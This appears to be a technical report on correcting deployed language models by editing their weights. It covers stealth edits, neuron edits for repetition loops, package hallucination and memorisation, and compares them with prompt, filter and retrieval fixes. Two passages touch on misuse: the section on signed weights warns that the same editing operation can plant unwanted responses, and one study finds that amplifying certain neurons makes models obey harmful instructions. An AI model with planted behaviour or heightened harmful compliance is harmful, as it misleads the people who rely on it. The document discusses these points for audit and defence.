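| Selectivity theorem | random prompts, for any target | a good estimate of the intrinsic dimension | false activation of at most 0.22% in GPT-J |
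| Worst-case proof | every input in a stated region | a network small enough to analyse | none yet for a large language model |

The test gives the lower limit here, and it works equally well for a whole jet-pack block. But the theorem covers every possible target, so the owner can use it to choose a layer and a threshold before finding any errors.

Both limits depend on how well the sample represents real use. Even at 0.015%, a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day would wrongly apply the correction to as many as 150 of them. Those are likely to be questions close to the target, which the owner should test separately.

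## Can a small edit repair a recurring fault?

A stealth edit corrects the response to one prompt, but some faults recur across many prompts. For example, a model might repeat itself whenever it writes a long list. To fix this with stealth edits, the owner would need a detector neuron for every list someone might request. The repetition also tends to start hundreds of tokens into an answer, where the text differs each time. A repair for such a fault has to change what existing neurons do on every prompt, so it lacks the protection of a narrow detector, and the selectivity theorem doesn't apply to it.

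### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to repair repetition loops with small edits to four of Google's Gemma 4 models. The models often looped when asked for long factual lists, such as the episodes of *The Wire* or the 88 constellations. In one case the smallest model, E2B, listed 47 constellations mostly correctly and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. With reasoning mode off, it looped on this prompt in seven of eight attempts.

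The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes every token the model has already used less likely, even when repeating it would be correct. At a penalty of 1.30, the E4B model produced broken code in at least 20 of 30 attempts at a long program in Rust. It replaced the real command "writeln!" with an invented one, "writable!". A penalty of 1.15 did not cause this problem in this test, and the larger 31B model worked at both settings.

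To find neurons to edit, the researchers recorded a looping answer and set the output of each layer's attention component or perceptron block to zero in turn, to see which ones affected the repeated token $t$. Within promising layers, they gave each neuron $k$ the score

$$S_k = -\sum_p a_k(p)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(t \mid \text{text up to } p)}{\partial a_k(p)},$$

where $a_k(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$. The score estimates how much the log-probability of the repeated token would change if the neuron added nothing. A negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop.

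The scores only suggested candidates. For E4B, the top 100 neurons from two looping answers to the same prompt overlapped by about 10% on average. The researchers therefore tried many edits and counted the loops in complete answers to eight prompts, with eight random seeds each and reasoning mode on or off.

This search found a neuron in E2B that the layer test would have missed. Layers 13 to 15 produced the repeated word, but the best neuron to edit was in layer 10. Zeroing it changed the word's probability by less than 0.0001 at the position tested. Lazaridis and colleagues think the neuron's small push towards the repeated word adds up over hundreds of tokens.

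Each edit multiplied a neuron's column $u_k$ by a fixed number and left its row unchanged, so the neuron still responded to the same inputs, but the edit scaled what it added. Zeroing three neurons in E2B left 4 of the original 13 loops, with the model now stuck on other constellations. Reversing the sign of one neuron's column removed all 13 loops but lowered one benchmark score by 2.6 points. The final edit multiplied that column by −0.8 and another neuron's column by 3. It also removed every loop, and no benchmark score fell by more than 0.74 points.

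The 31B model needed a much larger edit. The researchers zeroed 1,062 neurons in one layer, combining the top 1,000 for a list of *Firefly* episodes with the top 100 for *The Wire*. When they zeroed only neurons that ranked highly for both lists, at least 9 of the 13 loops in reasoning mode remained. The 26B model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The researchers switched off three experts that the router chose far more often during a loop than before it.

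They then froze the edits and tested them with new random seeds on six new prompts. Four were rewordings of prompts from the search, and two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. As a control, they made five random edits to each model, with the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers as the original edit.

| Model | Edit | Loops during the search, of 128 answers | Loops in the held-out test, of 96 answers | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
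|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons rescaled | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | in both modes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | with reasoning on |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | in neither mode |

Loops fell from 46 to 12 across 384 held-out answers. For E2B and 31B, the comparison with random edits was inconclusive only in the mode where the unedited model never looped. For 26B, selecting which experts to switch off didn't help, because switching off three random experts in the same layers worked about as well.

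All 46 loops came from the four reworded prompts, so the test shows that the repair holds for new wordings of the same lists, which a stealth edit would probably miss. It doesn't show that the repair works for other lists that cause loops. After allowing for the small sample of four prompts, the researchers found an overall reduction of 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each model on its own included zero.

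The one-neuron edit removed all 13 of E2B's loops during the search but did worse on new prompts. In the held-out test, it only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4, fixing five and causing three new ones.

### What the repair left behind

The four final edits caused no clear damage on the benchmarks. On five tests that included school mathematics and following instructions, no edit lowered a score by more than 0.9 points. On three other tests, which were not used to choose the edits, scores changed by between −3.4 and +4.0 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with 500 questions per test, a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

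With reasoning on, the edited E2B finished only 33 of 48 held-out answers, down from 44 before the edit, and named about 13 fewer distinct items per answer. The unedited model had not looped in this mode, so the edit did only harm there. E4B's lists stayed about as complete as before, with coverage rising from 88.2% to 89.3%.

When the larger models were allowed 4,000 or 8,000 tokens instead of about 1,500, they stopped repeating a phrase word for word but kept expressing doubt about the same fact and revising it, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. For three prompts prone to this problem, the table shows how 48 long answers ended.

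| Model | Finished | Stuck in a repetition loop | Still correcting itself at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, original | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 12 | 26 |
| 26B, original | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 26B, edited | 9 | 10 | 29 |

Both edited models looped less than the originals but finished fewer answers. On one prompt, the edit seems to have removed useful repetition. The original 31B model often checked its list of constellations by noting that there were none under W, X, Y or Z. It completed the list in five of eight attempts at 4,000 tokens. The edited model usually skipped this check and completed the list once. E2B and E4B had no such trouble with long answers and finished at least 46 of 48.

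The EdgeRunner AI researchers published all four edited models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and anyone can run them without extra software. On this evidence, E4B is the safest choice. Users of the 26B and 31B versions should test long answers first.

Similar edits reduced loops in other model families, but training could reduce them further. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons cut the number of looping answers from 181 to 104 on 400 new prompts. Training on pairs of better and worse continuations, and stopping early, cut it to zero, but 113 of the 181 answers that had looped still ran to the token limit. The same procedure gave E4B no net improvement, partly because it produced far fewer training pairs for that model.

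### Invented package names

Language models that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. This can break an installation, and it is a security risk if someone publishes a harmful package under the invented name. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents BOUND, a method developed to correct this tendency in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

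BOUND's edit is small compared with full retraining but much larger than a change to a few neurons. It first finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. It then trains a small added matrix, a LoRA adapter, for each of them. The adapters take up 731 kilobytes on average, about one twenty-thousandth of a fully retrained model. Training uses 50 prompts and minimises

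$$L = L_{\text{valid}} + 0.15\,L_{\text{invented}} + 0.03\,L_{\text{locality}}.$$

The first term rewards real package names, the second penalises invented ones, and the third keeps the model's other predictions close to the original.

On the 50 training prompts, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist fell from 44.6% to 9.0%, averaged over the three models. On hundreds of unseen prompts, it fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. The effect was weaker when the task changed. The share fell by about a third when the models wrote installation commands, but by only 12.8%, from 26.2% to 22.8%, when they wrote programs.

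Locate-and-edit methods worked poorly on this fault. MEMIT barely reduced invented package names. ROME cut the share of Llama 3.1's answers containing an invented name from 83% to 16%, but only 1% of its answers then contained a real package. A model can avoid inventing names by recommending nothing, so the rate of invented names is misleading by itself. BOUND had the same problem when Liu and colleagues removed the first term from its loss, after which Qwen3 named no real packages.

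Selecting the right matrices helped, but less than the training objective did. With five random matrices, the model invented about 22% of the packages it recommended, compared with 15% with the selected matrices. The test counted any existing package as valid, whether or not it suited the task. An edited model could therefore have improved its score by recommending familiar packages more often, and the results don't show how useful its recommendations were.

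### Passages the model has memorised

A model may also reproduce text from its training data, which matters if the text is private or under copyright. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) suppresses known passages by changing the columns of a few neurons. Each request covers one passage and the text that leads the model to reproduce it. That scope is almost as narrow as a stealth edit's, but the changed neurons have no detector and can affect any prompt.

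Suppose that the model scores token $t$ by taking the dot product of its final feature vector with a vector $m_t$, and let $M$ be the matrix with all these vectors as columns. To lower the score of the next memorised token, the method asks neuron $k$ to change its direct contribution by $\delta$ while leaving every other token's score alone. The closest possible change to its column is

$$\Delta u_k = \delta\,(MM^\top)^{-1}m_t.$$

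In the standard setting, the target contribution is 20 times as large as the original and opposite in direction. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, the method achieves only a fraction $c_t = m_t^\top(MM^\top)^{-1}m_t$ of the requested change. This multiplies the original contribution by $1-21c_t$, so the sign flips only if $c_t$ exceeds about 0.048. In a test that edited each passage at a single position, all 28 passages with a typical $c_t$ below 0.05 could still be recovered, compared with 43% of those with values of at least 0.20.

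The main version of the method chooses positions where an edit should work well. With at most five column updates per passage, it left 24% of 634 passages recoverable from OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 generated continuations closely matched it. Checking only the model's most likely continuation would have given 15%. REVS, an older method, left 32% recoverable and needed 376 updates on average, but it suppressed more passages than the newer method on three other models.

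The edits also disrupted correct predictions of the same tokens in other text. This happened in 19% of test contexts where the unedited model had predicted one of these tokens correctly, compared with 4% for REVS. Allowing 20 updates left only 2% of passages recoverable but raised the disruption rate to 53%. Scores on broad benchmarks barely changed, because each benchmark contains few contexts that depend on the edited tokens.

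Hakimi and colleagues also tested sequential editing by adding 100 edits to the same model and keeping each one, in three different orders. After 50 edits, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from its original 16.6. After 100, it had risen by 53 on average, and the score on a test of everyday reasoning had dropped by 15 points. The increase in perplexity ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1 after the same 100 requests.

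Suppressing a passage also doesn't remove the information in it. The researchers tested for close copies of 20-token continuations, so their test would have missed a paraphrase. A different prompt might also still produce the original passage.

### Neurons that predict false answers

The most ambitious small edit would make a model give fewer false answers in general. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave this idea some support in *H-Neurons*, which found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict whether its answer was false. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then selected the predictive neurons using a simple classifier with a penalty that pushed most of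 its weights to zero.

The classifiers correctly sorted 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for randomly chosen neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, for most models, on questions about things that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with 43% accuracy on questions about nonexistent things, worse than guessing.

The researchers then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, so they more often accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. The neurons therefore influence compliance, which can lead to false answers. But these tests did not measure whether ordinary factual answers became more accurate, and Gao and colleagues concluded that effective control requires more than simply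 suppressing or amplifying the neurons.

Two studies from 2026 measured accuracy directly and found almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons in the same way for six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. When they set these neurons to zero in three models, the rate of false answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activations changed the rate by even less.

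They also found that the neurons were mostly specific to one subject. They measured how well classifiers predicted false answers with the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC averaged 0.78 when they tested a classifier on the subject it was trained on and 0.56 when they tested it on another. Part of this drop may come from differences in task rather than subject, since one dataset involved classifying the sentiment of financial news and another involved finding flaws in code. Gao and colleagues had transferred their classifiers only between sets of factual questions.

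In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied medical questions with four models and four datasets. They could predict false answers from a single layer, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. They then changed the most predictive neurons, and separately shifted the layer's activations along directions that distinguished false answers from correct ones. Neither change worked significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Several tests were too small to detect a moderate effect because the models made few errors on one dataset, but the better-powered tests also found no advantage.

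The null results may not contradict the earlier finding, because suppressing the neurons could make a model less likely to guess without adding to its knowledge. Vaddi and Vaddi labelled each answer by comparing it with the correct one, so a model that switched from a wrong guess to "I don't know" would probably not have scored higher.

### Why a neuron can signal an error without controlling it

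A classifier needs only a few neurons that vary with the error, but an edit has to change enough of what produces the answer. Suppose an unfamiliar question activates 1,000 neurons, and each activation is a shared signal plus independent noise. Averaging 25 of them reduces the noise to a fifth and gives a good estimate of the signal. But if all 1,000 neurons contribute equally to the answer, zeroing those 25 removes only 2.5% of the total effect.

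The medical results are consistent with this. In each model, 500 randomly chosen neurons predicted false answers almost as well as the best selection, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Careful selection helped mainly when fewer than about 50 neurons were used. The most predictive neurons were also mostly different from one token position to another, although the overall pattern of activity was similar.

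The penalty that selects a sparse set of neurons can make the set look more important than it is. When several neurons carry the same information, the classifier can keep one and leave out the others, which still influence the model's output after an edit. A neuron may also respond to a question's difficulty without affecting the answer.

The Gemma 4 search avoided some of these problems by scoring neurons on their estimated effect on the repeated token and then testing each edit on whole answers. That may be one reason the search succeeded where edits to predictive neurons failed. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened in only one layer, and they note that changes across several layers might still work.

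### Why missing knowledge is harder to repair

Better selection would not solve the whole problem, because suppressing a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. Suppose a model gives one wrong name a probability of 40% and the right name 1%, with the rest spread over other wrong names. If an edit completely removes that wrong name, the probability of the right name rises to only 1.7%, and the model will most likely give another wrong name.

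The faults that small edits repaired did not require this kind of new knowledge. To stop looping or reciting a passage, a model only has to continue differently, and many continuations will do. The models had already learned many real package names, and BOUND trained them on real names as well as against invented ones. Over-compliance may belong in the same group, since a model can reject a false premise or respond that it lacks the answer without learning a new fact.

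Even the successful repairs were limited when a task depended on facts. The edited 31B model stopped repeating one episode title but kept searching for the right one until it ran out of tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues think a missing fact is a likely cause, though their experiments don't establish this. A stealth edit can supply such a fact, but only for one prompt at a time. In these studies, changing a few neurons never made a model more accurate across a whole subject.

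## When should a deployed model be corrected by editing its weights?

The owner of a deployed model can often correct a wrong answer without changing the weights. The software around the model can replace the answer, filter it or add information to the prompt. Editing the weights makes sense mainly when the owner can't change that software and the prompt that triggers the wrong answer nearly always arrives in the same form.

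| Fix | Access needed | Speed | Covers rewordings? | Side effects | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | serving software | minutes | only those on the list | none on other prompts | delete the rule |
| Output filter | serving software | minutes for a simple pattern | yes, if the wrong answer is easy to recognise | may block right answers | delete the filter |
| System-prompt instruction | text before each question | minutes | usually | can affect any answer | delete the sentence |
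| Learned prefix | the model's input vectors | hours | yes, for a general tendency | affects every answer | drop the prefix |
| Retrieval | prompt and a document store | minutes, if the system exists | yes, if the search finds the right text | bad documents mislead the model | change the document |
| Fine-tuning | weights | minutes to hours | often | can affect any answer | restore the old weights |
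| Stealth edit | weights | under a minute, plus release | rarely | very few | restore one row and column |

The times for rules, filters, instructions and retrieval are rough estimates for a service that is already running. The others come from experiments.

### Fixes that leave the weights alone

An output filter checks the answer after the model has written it, so the wording of the question doesn't matter. If a shop's assistant wrongly promises refunds within 60 days, a filter can hold back every answer that contains both "refund" and "60 days", but it would also hold back a correct answer about a product that does have a 60-day refund period. A more elaborate version, *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), uses structured feedback on an answer's factual accuracy to generate a corrected one. It requires no retraining and improved factual precision on several datasets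 of long answers, but it adds work to each answer it checks and needs a source of feedback.

A system-prompt instruction is text that the service puts before every question. Evidence that such instructions work is mixed. In *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, Yang and Lo (2024) placed a comment explaining the right code before the point where CodeGen, a model for programmers, had to continue. With the comment, the smaller CodeGen model reproduced known bugs 7.6% less often. Training a small added matrix (LoRA) cut those bugs by 41%. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that the instruction "Generate safe responses" reduced toxic output only marginally.

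Both tests involved changing a habit, which is harder than supplying a missing fact. A fact such as "Customers can return items within 30 days" gives the model something definite to use, including on related questions. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, adding the new fact to the prompt through retrieval worked better than every method that changed the parameters.

Sutton and colleagues object that retrieval needs an external source of information and doesn't correct specific hallucinations. Needing a source matters little to a company that already publishes its policies. The second objection holds when the search finds the wrong page or the model ignores the right one, but the model's owner can test for both failures.

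A learned prefix falls between an instruction and a change to the weights. Arif and colleagues train 50 vectors, placed before the vectors for the user's text, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They first train the prefix to make the model imitate responses from a safer model, then use pairs of responses to train it to favor the safer model's response over the original one. The training data can come from a safer model that the owner can reach only through an online service, and a supplier can send the finished prefix to customers who run the model themselves.

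For Llama 2 7B, the prefix cut toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA adapter with about 200 times as many parameters. This comparison slightly overstates the prefix's advantage in size, because a much smaller LoRA adapter also reached 69%. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5%, and LoRA slowed it by 22% to 24%, though an owner can usually avoid LoRA's delay by adding its matrices to the model's weights.

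Prefixes are hard to combine. When Arif and colleagues averaged a prefix trained to reduce toxicity with one trained to reduce gender bias, the model again produced toxic output for every toxicity test prompt. Training a single prefix on both problems in turn, with some of the earlier examples mixed in, worked better, but the toxic rate was still 58%, compared with 43% for the prefix trained on toxicity alone. A prefix is suited to correcting one broad tendency, while thousands of separate corrections would need something like a jet-pack block.

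These fixes can also switch off existing stealth edits, because they change the text before the question. It is better to settle that text first and make any edits afterwards.

### Would a stored answer outside the model do the same job?

A stealth edit stores one answer for one prompt. A lookup table in the serving software can do the same. If a prompt matches an entry, the software returns the stored answer without running the model.

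For a service that the owner runs, the table is usually better than an edit. It responds only to questions on its list, so the owner doesn't need to estimate intrinsic dimension. It doesn't use up a neuron in the model. The owner can set it to ignore capitalization and extra spaces, and to check only the user's question so that changes to the hidden instructions don't break it. The table also returns the corrected answer word for word, whereas an edited model may add something false after it. Staff who know nothing about language models can read the table and delete an entry.

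The table works only in the software that contains it. A company that publishes an open-weight model can't add a rule to the software of everyone who runs the model on their own machines, but it can publish corrected weights. An in-place edit keeps the model's size and structure, so the new file works wherever the old one did. The repaired Gemma 4 models that EdgeRunner AI published work this way. A jet-pack block is less convenient because the program that loads the model has to support the extra block.

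A stealth edit is least reliable when other people run the edited model. They may use different instructions, chat formats or languages, and the publisher can't compute a detector for all of them. In the tests with GRACE, corrections mostly failed once an instruction came before the question, which suggests that many users of the edited file would still get the old answer. Users who never download the new file would certainly still get it. For a widely shared model, fine-tuning before the next release will often reach more of the people who need the correction.

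This leaves fairly few cases in which a stealth edit is the best choice. In these cases, the model runs somewhere the owner can't install a rule, and the prompt is fixed. Examples are a device with a few preset questions and a program that fills in the same template for another program to read. An edit might also suit an owner who can replace a weight file quickly but must wait months for a software release.

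### How fast is a fix "on the fly"?

Each in-place edit, including the evaluation, took Sutton and colleagues about 20 to 30 seconds on an RTX 4090 or A100 graphics card. All three of their models fit on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The other experiments took longer, but they corrected tendencies rather than single answers.

| Fix and model | What it corrected | Time | Numbers trained or replaced |
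|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth edit, Llama 3 8B | one answer | 20–30 seconds, with testing | 8,192 |
| LoRA, CodeGen 350M | leaked email addresses | 5 minutes | not given |
| Learned prefix, Llama 2 7B | toxic output | 1.7 hours | about 205,000 |
| LoRA, Llama 2 7B | toxic output | 2.0 to 2.3 hours | 2.5 to 40 million |

In a five-minute repair, Yang and Lo trained the model on 640 pieces of code in which placeholders had replaced the email addresses. This reduced leaks from about 86 addresses per 1,000 outputs to fewer than one.

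Yang and Lo call such repairs hotfixes, a term from software engineering. A hotfix is a small, temporary fix for one urgent problem. It has to be quick to obtain, but it does not have to be correct under all conditions. Yang and Lo distinguish online hotfixes, which take effect while the service keeps running, from offline hotfixes, which require a restart. Changing the prompt is an online hotfix, while changing the weights is an offline one because the owner must reload the model.

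By this definition, a stealth edit is an offline hotfix, no matter how quickly the owner computes it. In principle, a program could overwrite one row and one column in a graphics card's memory between two requests. But a large service runs many copies of a model, and they would give different answers until all of them were updated. The service may also have stored keys and values computed with the old weights. A rolling restart, in which a few copies reload at a time, avoids an interruption and is easier to check.

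At two bytes per number, a stealth edit to Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 kilobytes. The LoRA hotfix for the larger CodeGen model took up 13.9 megabytes, compared with 5.69 gigabytes for the full model. A company that distributes models to customers' computers could send either kind of patch instead of the whole model.

Quick repairs to shared weights can also degrade a model's performance. The LoRA hotfix for buggy code lowered the larger CodeGen model's score on a programming test from 32.9 to 30.4. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions raised the score to 31.1, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But the test had only 164 problems, and perplexity still rose 32%, from 2.90 to 3.83.

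None of the sources discussed here documents a model provider using stealth edits in a live service. A US patent, *Systems and methods for updating large language models* (Mishra, Soliman and colleagues, 2025), suggests some commercial interest in related methods. It describes finding the layer most responsible for an undesired response, taken to be the one with the largest average gradient, and using a small network to update only that layer's weights. This changes far more than one neuron, and a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the method.

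### A wrong refund period, from report to release

A hypothetical retailer's support assistant tells a customer that refunds are available for 60 days, but the real period is 30 days. The assistant runs on the retailer's website and on offline kiosks in its shops. Each kiosk has a button labelled "How long do I have to return something?", which always sends the same text to the model.

Staff first save the exact input that produced the error, including the hidden instructions, any retrieved documents and the earlier conversation. They run it many times, because the model chooses its words with some randomness, and try several rewordings. They also check the company's help pages. If an old page still gives 60 days, the model may be repeating it, and the staff should correct the page.

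If the pages are right and the model is wrong, the best fix on the website is to put the refund policy into the prompt whenever a customer mentions returns. This covers most wordings and helps with questions such as "I bought this five weeks ago, can I bring it back?" While staff test the change, a filter can hold back answers that promise a refund after 60 days, since a wrong promise can cost the company money, as it did Air Canada.

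The kiosks' manufacturer updates the software twice a year, but the retailer can replace the weight file overnight. The button always sends the same prompt, so a narrow detector is enough to correct the answer. Staff should confirm that the software adds nothing variable to the prompt, such as the date or the name of the shop. The edit will probably not help customers who type their own questions on the kiosk.

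The retailer saves the old row and column, then makes the edit with the kiosk's full input as the target prompt. The new answer should be a whole sentence, such as "You can return most items within 30 days of delivery." If gradient descent fits only the words "30 days", the model may generate made-up conditions after them.

Testing covers four groups of prompts:

- **The button's prompt.** Staff run it several hundred times with the kiosk's normal settings and read the complete answers.
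- **Rewordings.** They count how many still bring up the wrong period. Many probably will, so the record should describe the button as corrected and the underlying error as still open.
- **Near neighbours.** Questions about exchanges, warranties, sale items and how long a refund takes to arrive all need different answers. The detector's score should be well below zero for each. If one scores above zero, staff can lower the threshold or move the centre point towards that question's feature vector.
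- **Ordinary questions.** If none of 20,000 logged prompts activates the detector, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate on similar traffic is below 0.015%.

The staff also run the model with the overwritten neuron set to zero to see how losing it affects other answers. Tests can't show that every untried prompt is safe, so the retailer releases the edit in stages. It starts with 20 kiosks, whose software the manufacturer has modified to record the detector's score.

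Each press of the button should activate the detector exactly once. If customers press it 400 times in the first week and the detector activates 412 times, at least 12 activations were false. Even a total of 400 wouldn't rule out errors, because ten missed presses and ten false activations would cancel out. The kiosks should therefore record whether each activation followed a press, but they don't need to store what customers typed. If all 400 presses produce the right answer, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.75%. It might then extend the edit to a tenth of the kiosks, and later to all of them.

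The retailer should decide in advance what would stop the release. Even one false activation that changes a warranty answer might be reason enough. Staff would then restore the old weights and investigate.

After the next software update, the kiosks can look up the refund period in a small policy file, and the retailer can remove the edit. If the edit stayed and the period later changed to 45 days, the edit would be wrong, and the updated file might not override it.

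### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

An owner who edits a model may later fine-tune it for another purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits made with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND survive fine-tuning, using 254 combinations of models, datasets, editing methods and training methods. Most of the edits became less effective. The largest fall came after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, when training with LoRA reduced the edits' success rate from 93% to 50%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that edited facts could be vulnerable to training on unrelated data.

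An edit can fail even if later training leaves the weights that hold it unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the edited layers could remove edits. Training only the other layers also removed them, and did so more effectively than training the whole model.

Neither study tested stealth edits, but the way these edits work suggests a similar weakness. Fine-tuning on ordinary text should leave the edited weights mostly unchanged. While the detector is off, its output and the slope of its activation function are both practically zero, so the detector's row and the correction vector get almost no gradient. But training in earlier layers changes the target prompt's feature vector and can move it out of the detector's narrow cap.

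A second risk is weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks weights. In a jet-pack block the target's score is $10{,}000 - 9{,}950 = 50$. If weight decay shrinks the row by 0.5% and leaves the bias unchanged, the score becomes $9{,}950 - 9{,}950 = 0$ and the correction disappears.

It is safer to fine-tune first and edit afterwards. An owner who has already made edits can remove them, fine-tune the model, and run all the target prompts again. Training may have corrected some of the answers, and the owner can rebuild the edits for the rest from the saved prompts and correct answers. At 20 to 30 seconds each, rebuilding 10,000 edits would take about 56 to 83 hours on one graphics card, or a few hours on 20 cards.

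### What compression does to an edit

Owners often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) combined both with three ways of editing Llama 3 8B: MEMIT, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. Edits worked less well as compression increased. With quantisation, the steepest losses came between four bits and two bits per weight.

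It was generally better to prune a model before editing it. Quantising before editing also worked better with AWQ, but editing first worked better with GPTQ.

A compressed model can score well on general tests and still lose its edits. In *UniComp* (2026), quantised models kept more than 97% of their original performance on tests of knowledge. Those tests average over many questions, so they show little about whether a few corrected answers survived. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that general scores poorly predicted whether edits and compression worked together.

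A stealth edit is sensitive to the number format. The jet-pack block's bias is −9,950, but Meta distributes Llama 3 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can store only multiples of 64 in this range, so the bias would become −9,920. The target prompt would then score 80 instead of 50, and the cap would widen from 5.7 to 7.3 degrees. The correction would also be 60% too strong, unless the owner had fitted it with the rounded detector in place. Storing the biases as 32-bit numbers and doing the detector's arithmetic at that precision avoids the problem and adds little overhead.

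When compression is stronger, the owner should compute the detectors on the compressed model, because rounding in earlier layers changes the feature vectors. An owner who publishes several compressed versions needs to build and test the edit separately for each.

### Can an owner take an edit back out?

The decision to edit a deployed model's weights depends on whether the owner kept a copy of the old ones. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested whether edits can be undone without that copy. They changed facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then used the same method to change each fact back. After they edited GPT-J with ROME and reversed the edit, the model again preferred the original answer to the edited one in 99.9% of 1,000 cases.

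The second edit restored the answer by adding another change on top of the first, so the rest of the model did not return to its earlier state. GPT-J's perplexity on ordinary text was typically 0.01% above its original value after the first ROME edit and 0.04% above it after the reversal. Fine-tuning a single layer raised perplexity much more, to 2% above the original after the edit and 8% after the reversal.

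Four of the 1,000 ROME edits made perplexity rise drastically, and reversing them did not repair the model. MEMIT caused no such collapses. The same four facts caused the collapse in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Two concerned twin cities, such as Chicago and Warsaw, and two concerned the location of a place.

The owner can undo a stealth edit without making a second one, by restoring the saved row, column and any bias. This returns the model exactly to its previous state if nothing else has changed, and any later stealth edits can stay. But if someone has fine-tuned the model in the meantime, the saved values no longer match the weights around them. Deleting a correction from a jet-pack block avoids this problem.

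### Signed weights and a record of every edit

The operation that corrects a model by editing its weights can also plant unwanted responses in it. People who run a model therefore need a way to check which changes its owner approved.

A digital signature lets anyone with the owner's public key check that a weight file is the one the owner signed. The owner creates it by computing a short fingerprint of the complete file and signing that fingerprint with a private key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so every approved edit needs a new signature. The signature shows where the file came from, but not whether its edits are good.

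That requires a record. For each edit, the owner should keep:

- the exact target prompt, the old answer, the new answer and the evidence for the new one
- the fingerprints of the model before and after the edit
- the layer, neuron, threshold, gain and centre point
- the old row, column and bias
- the test results, the stages of the release and the number of activations
- the people who requested and approved the edit, and a date for reviewing it

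Stealth edits are unusually easy to check against a record of changes. An auditor with the old and new weight files can subtract one from the other. After a single in-place edit to Llama 3 8B, at most 8,192 numbers should differ, all in one row and one column. Any other difference is a change the record doesn't explain. Fine-tuning can alter every weight slightly, so the same comparison would reveal little about how the model's answers had changed.

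The record also helps when staff leave or the model moves to a new supplier. Without it, the people who take over may not know why the model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt, or which corrections to redo after the next round of training.

### What EU law says about small changes

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most large language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the change must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

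A stealth edit is far below the threshold. Training Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly $7\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is about $2.4\times10^{23}$. At 30 seconds per edit, an A100 card running at full speed performs about $10^{16}$ operations, so a company would have to make more than 20 million edits to reach the threshold. The guidelines don't mention stealth edits by name, but the Commission's FAQ says that most fine-tuning and minor modifications will not make a company a provider.

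The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the original provider's later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. Providers generally must keep their technical documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle, with some exemptions for open-source models. A record of edits would help them do this.

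The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover general-purpose models, while the Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, regardless of the computing power used. Sutton and colleagues suggest stealth edits for models that may already be certified. The owner of a high-risk system would have to consider the effects of the new answer, even if the edit changed only one neuron.
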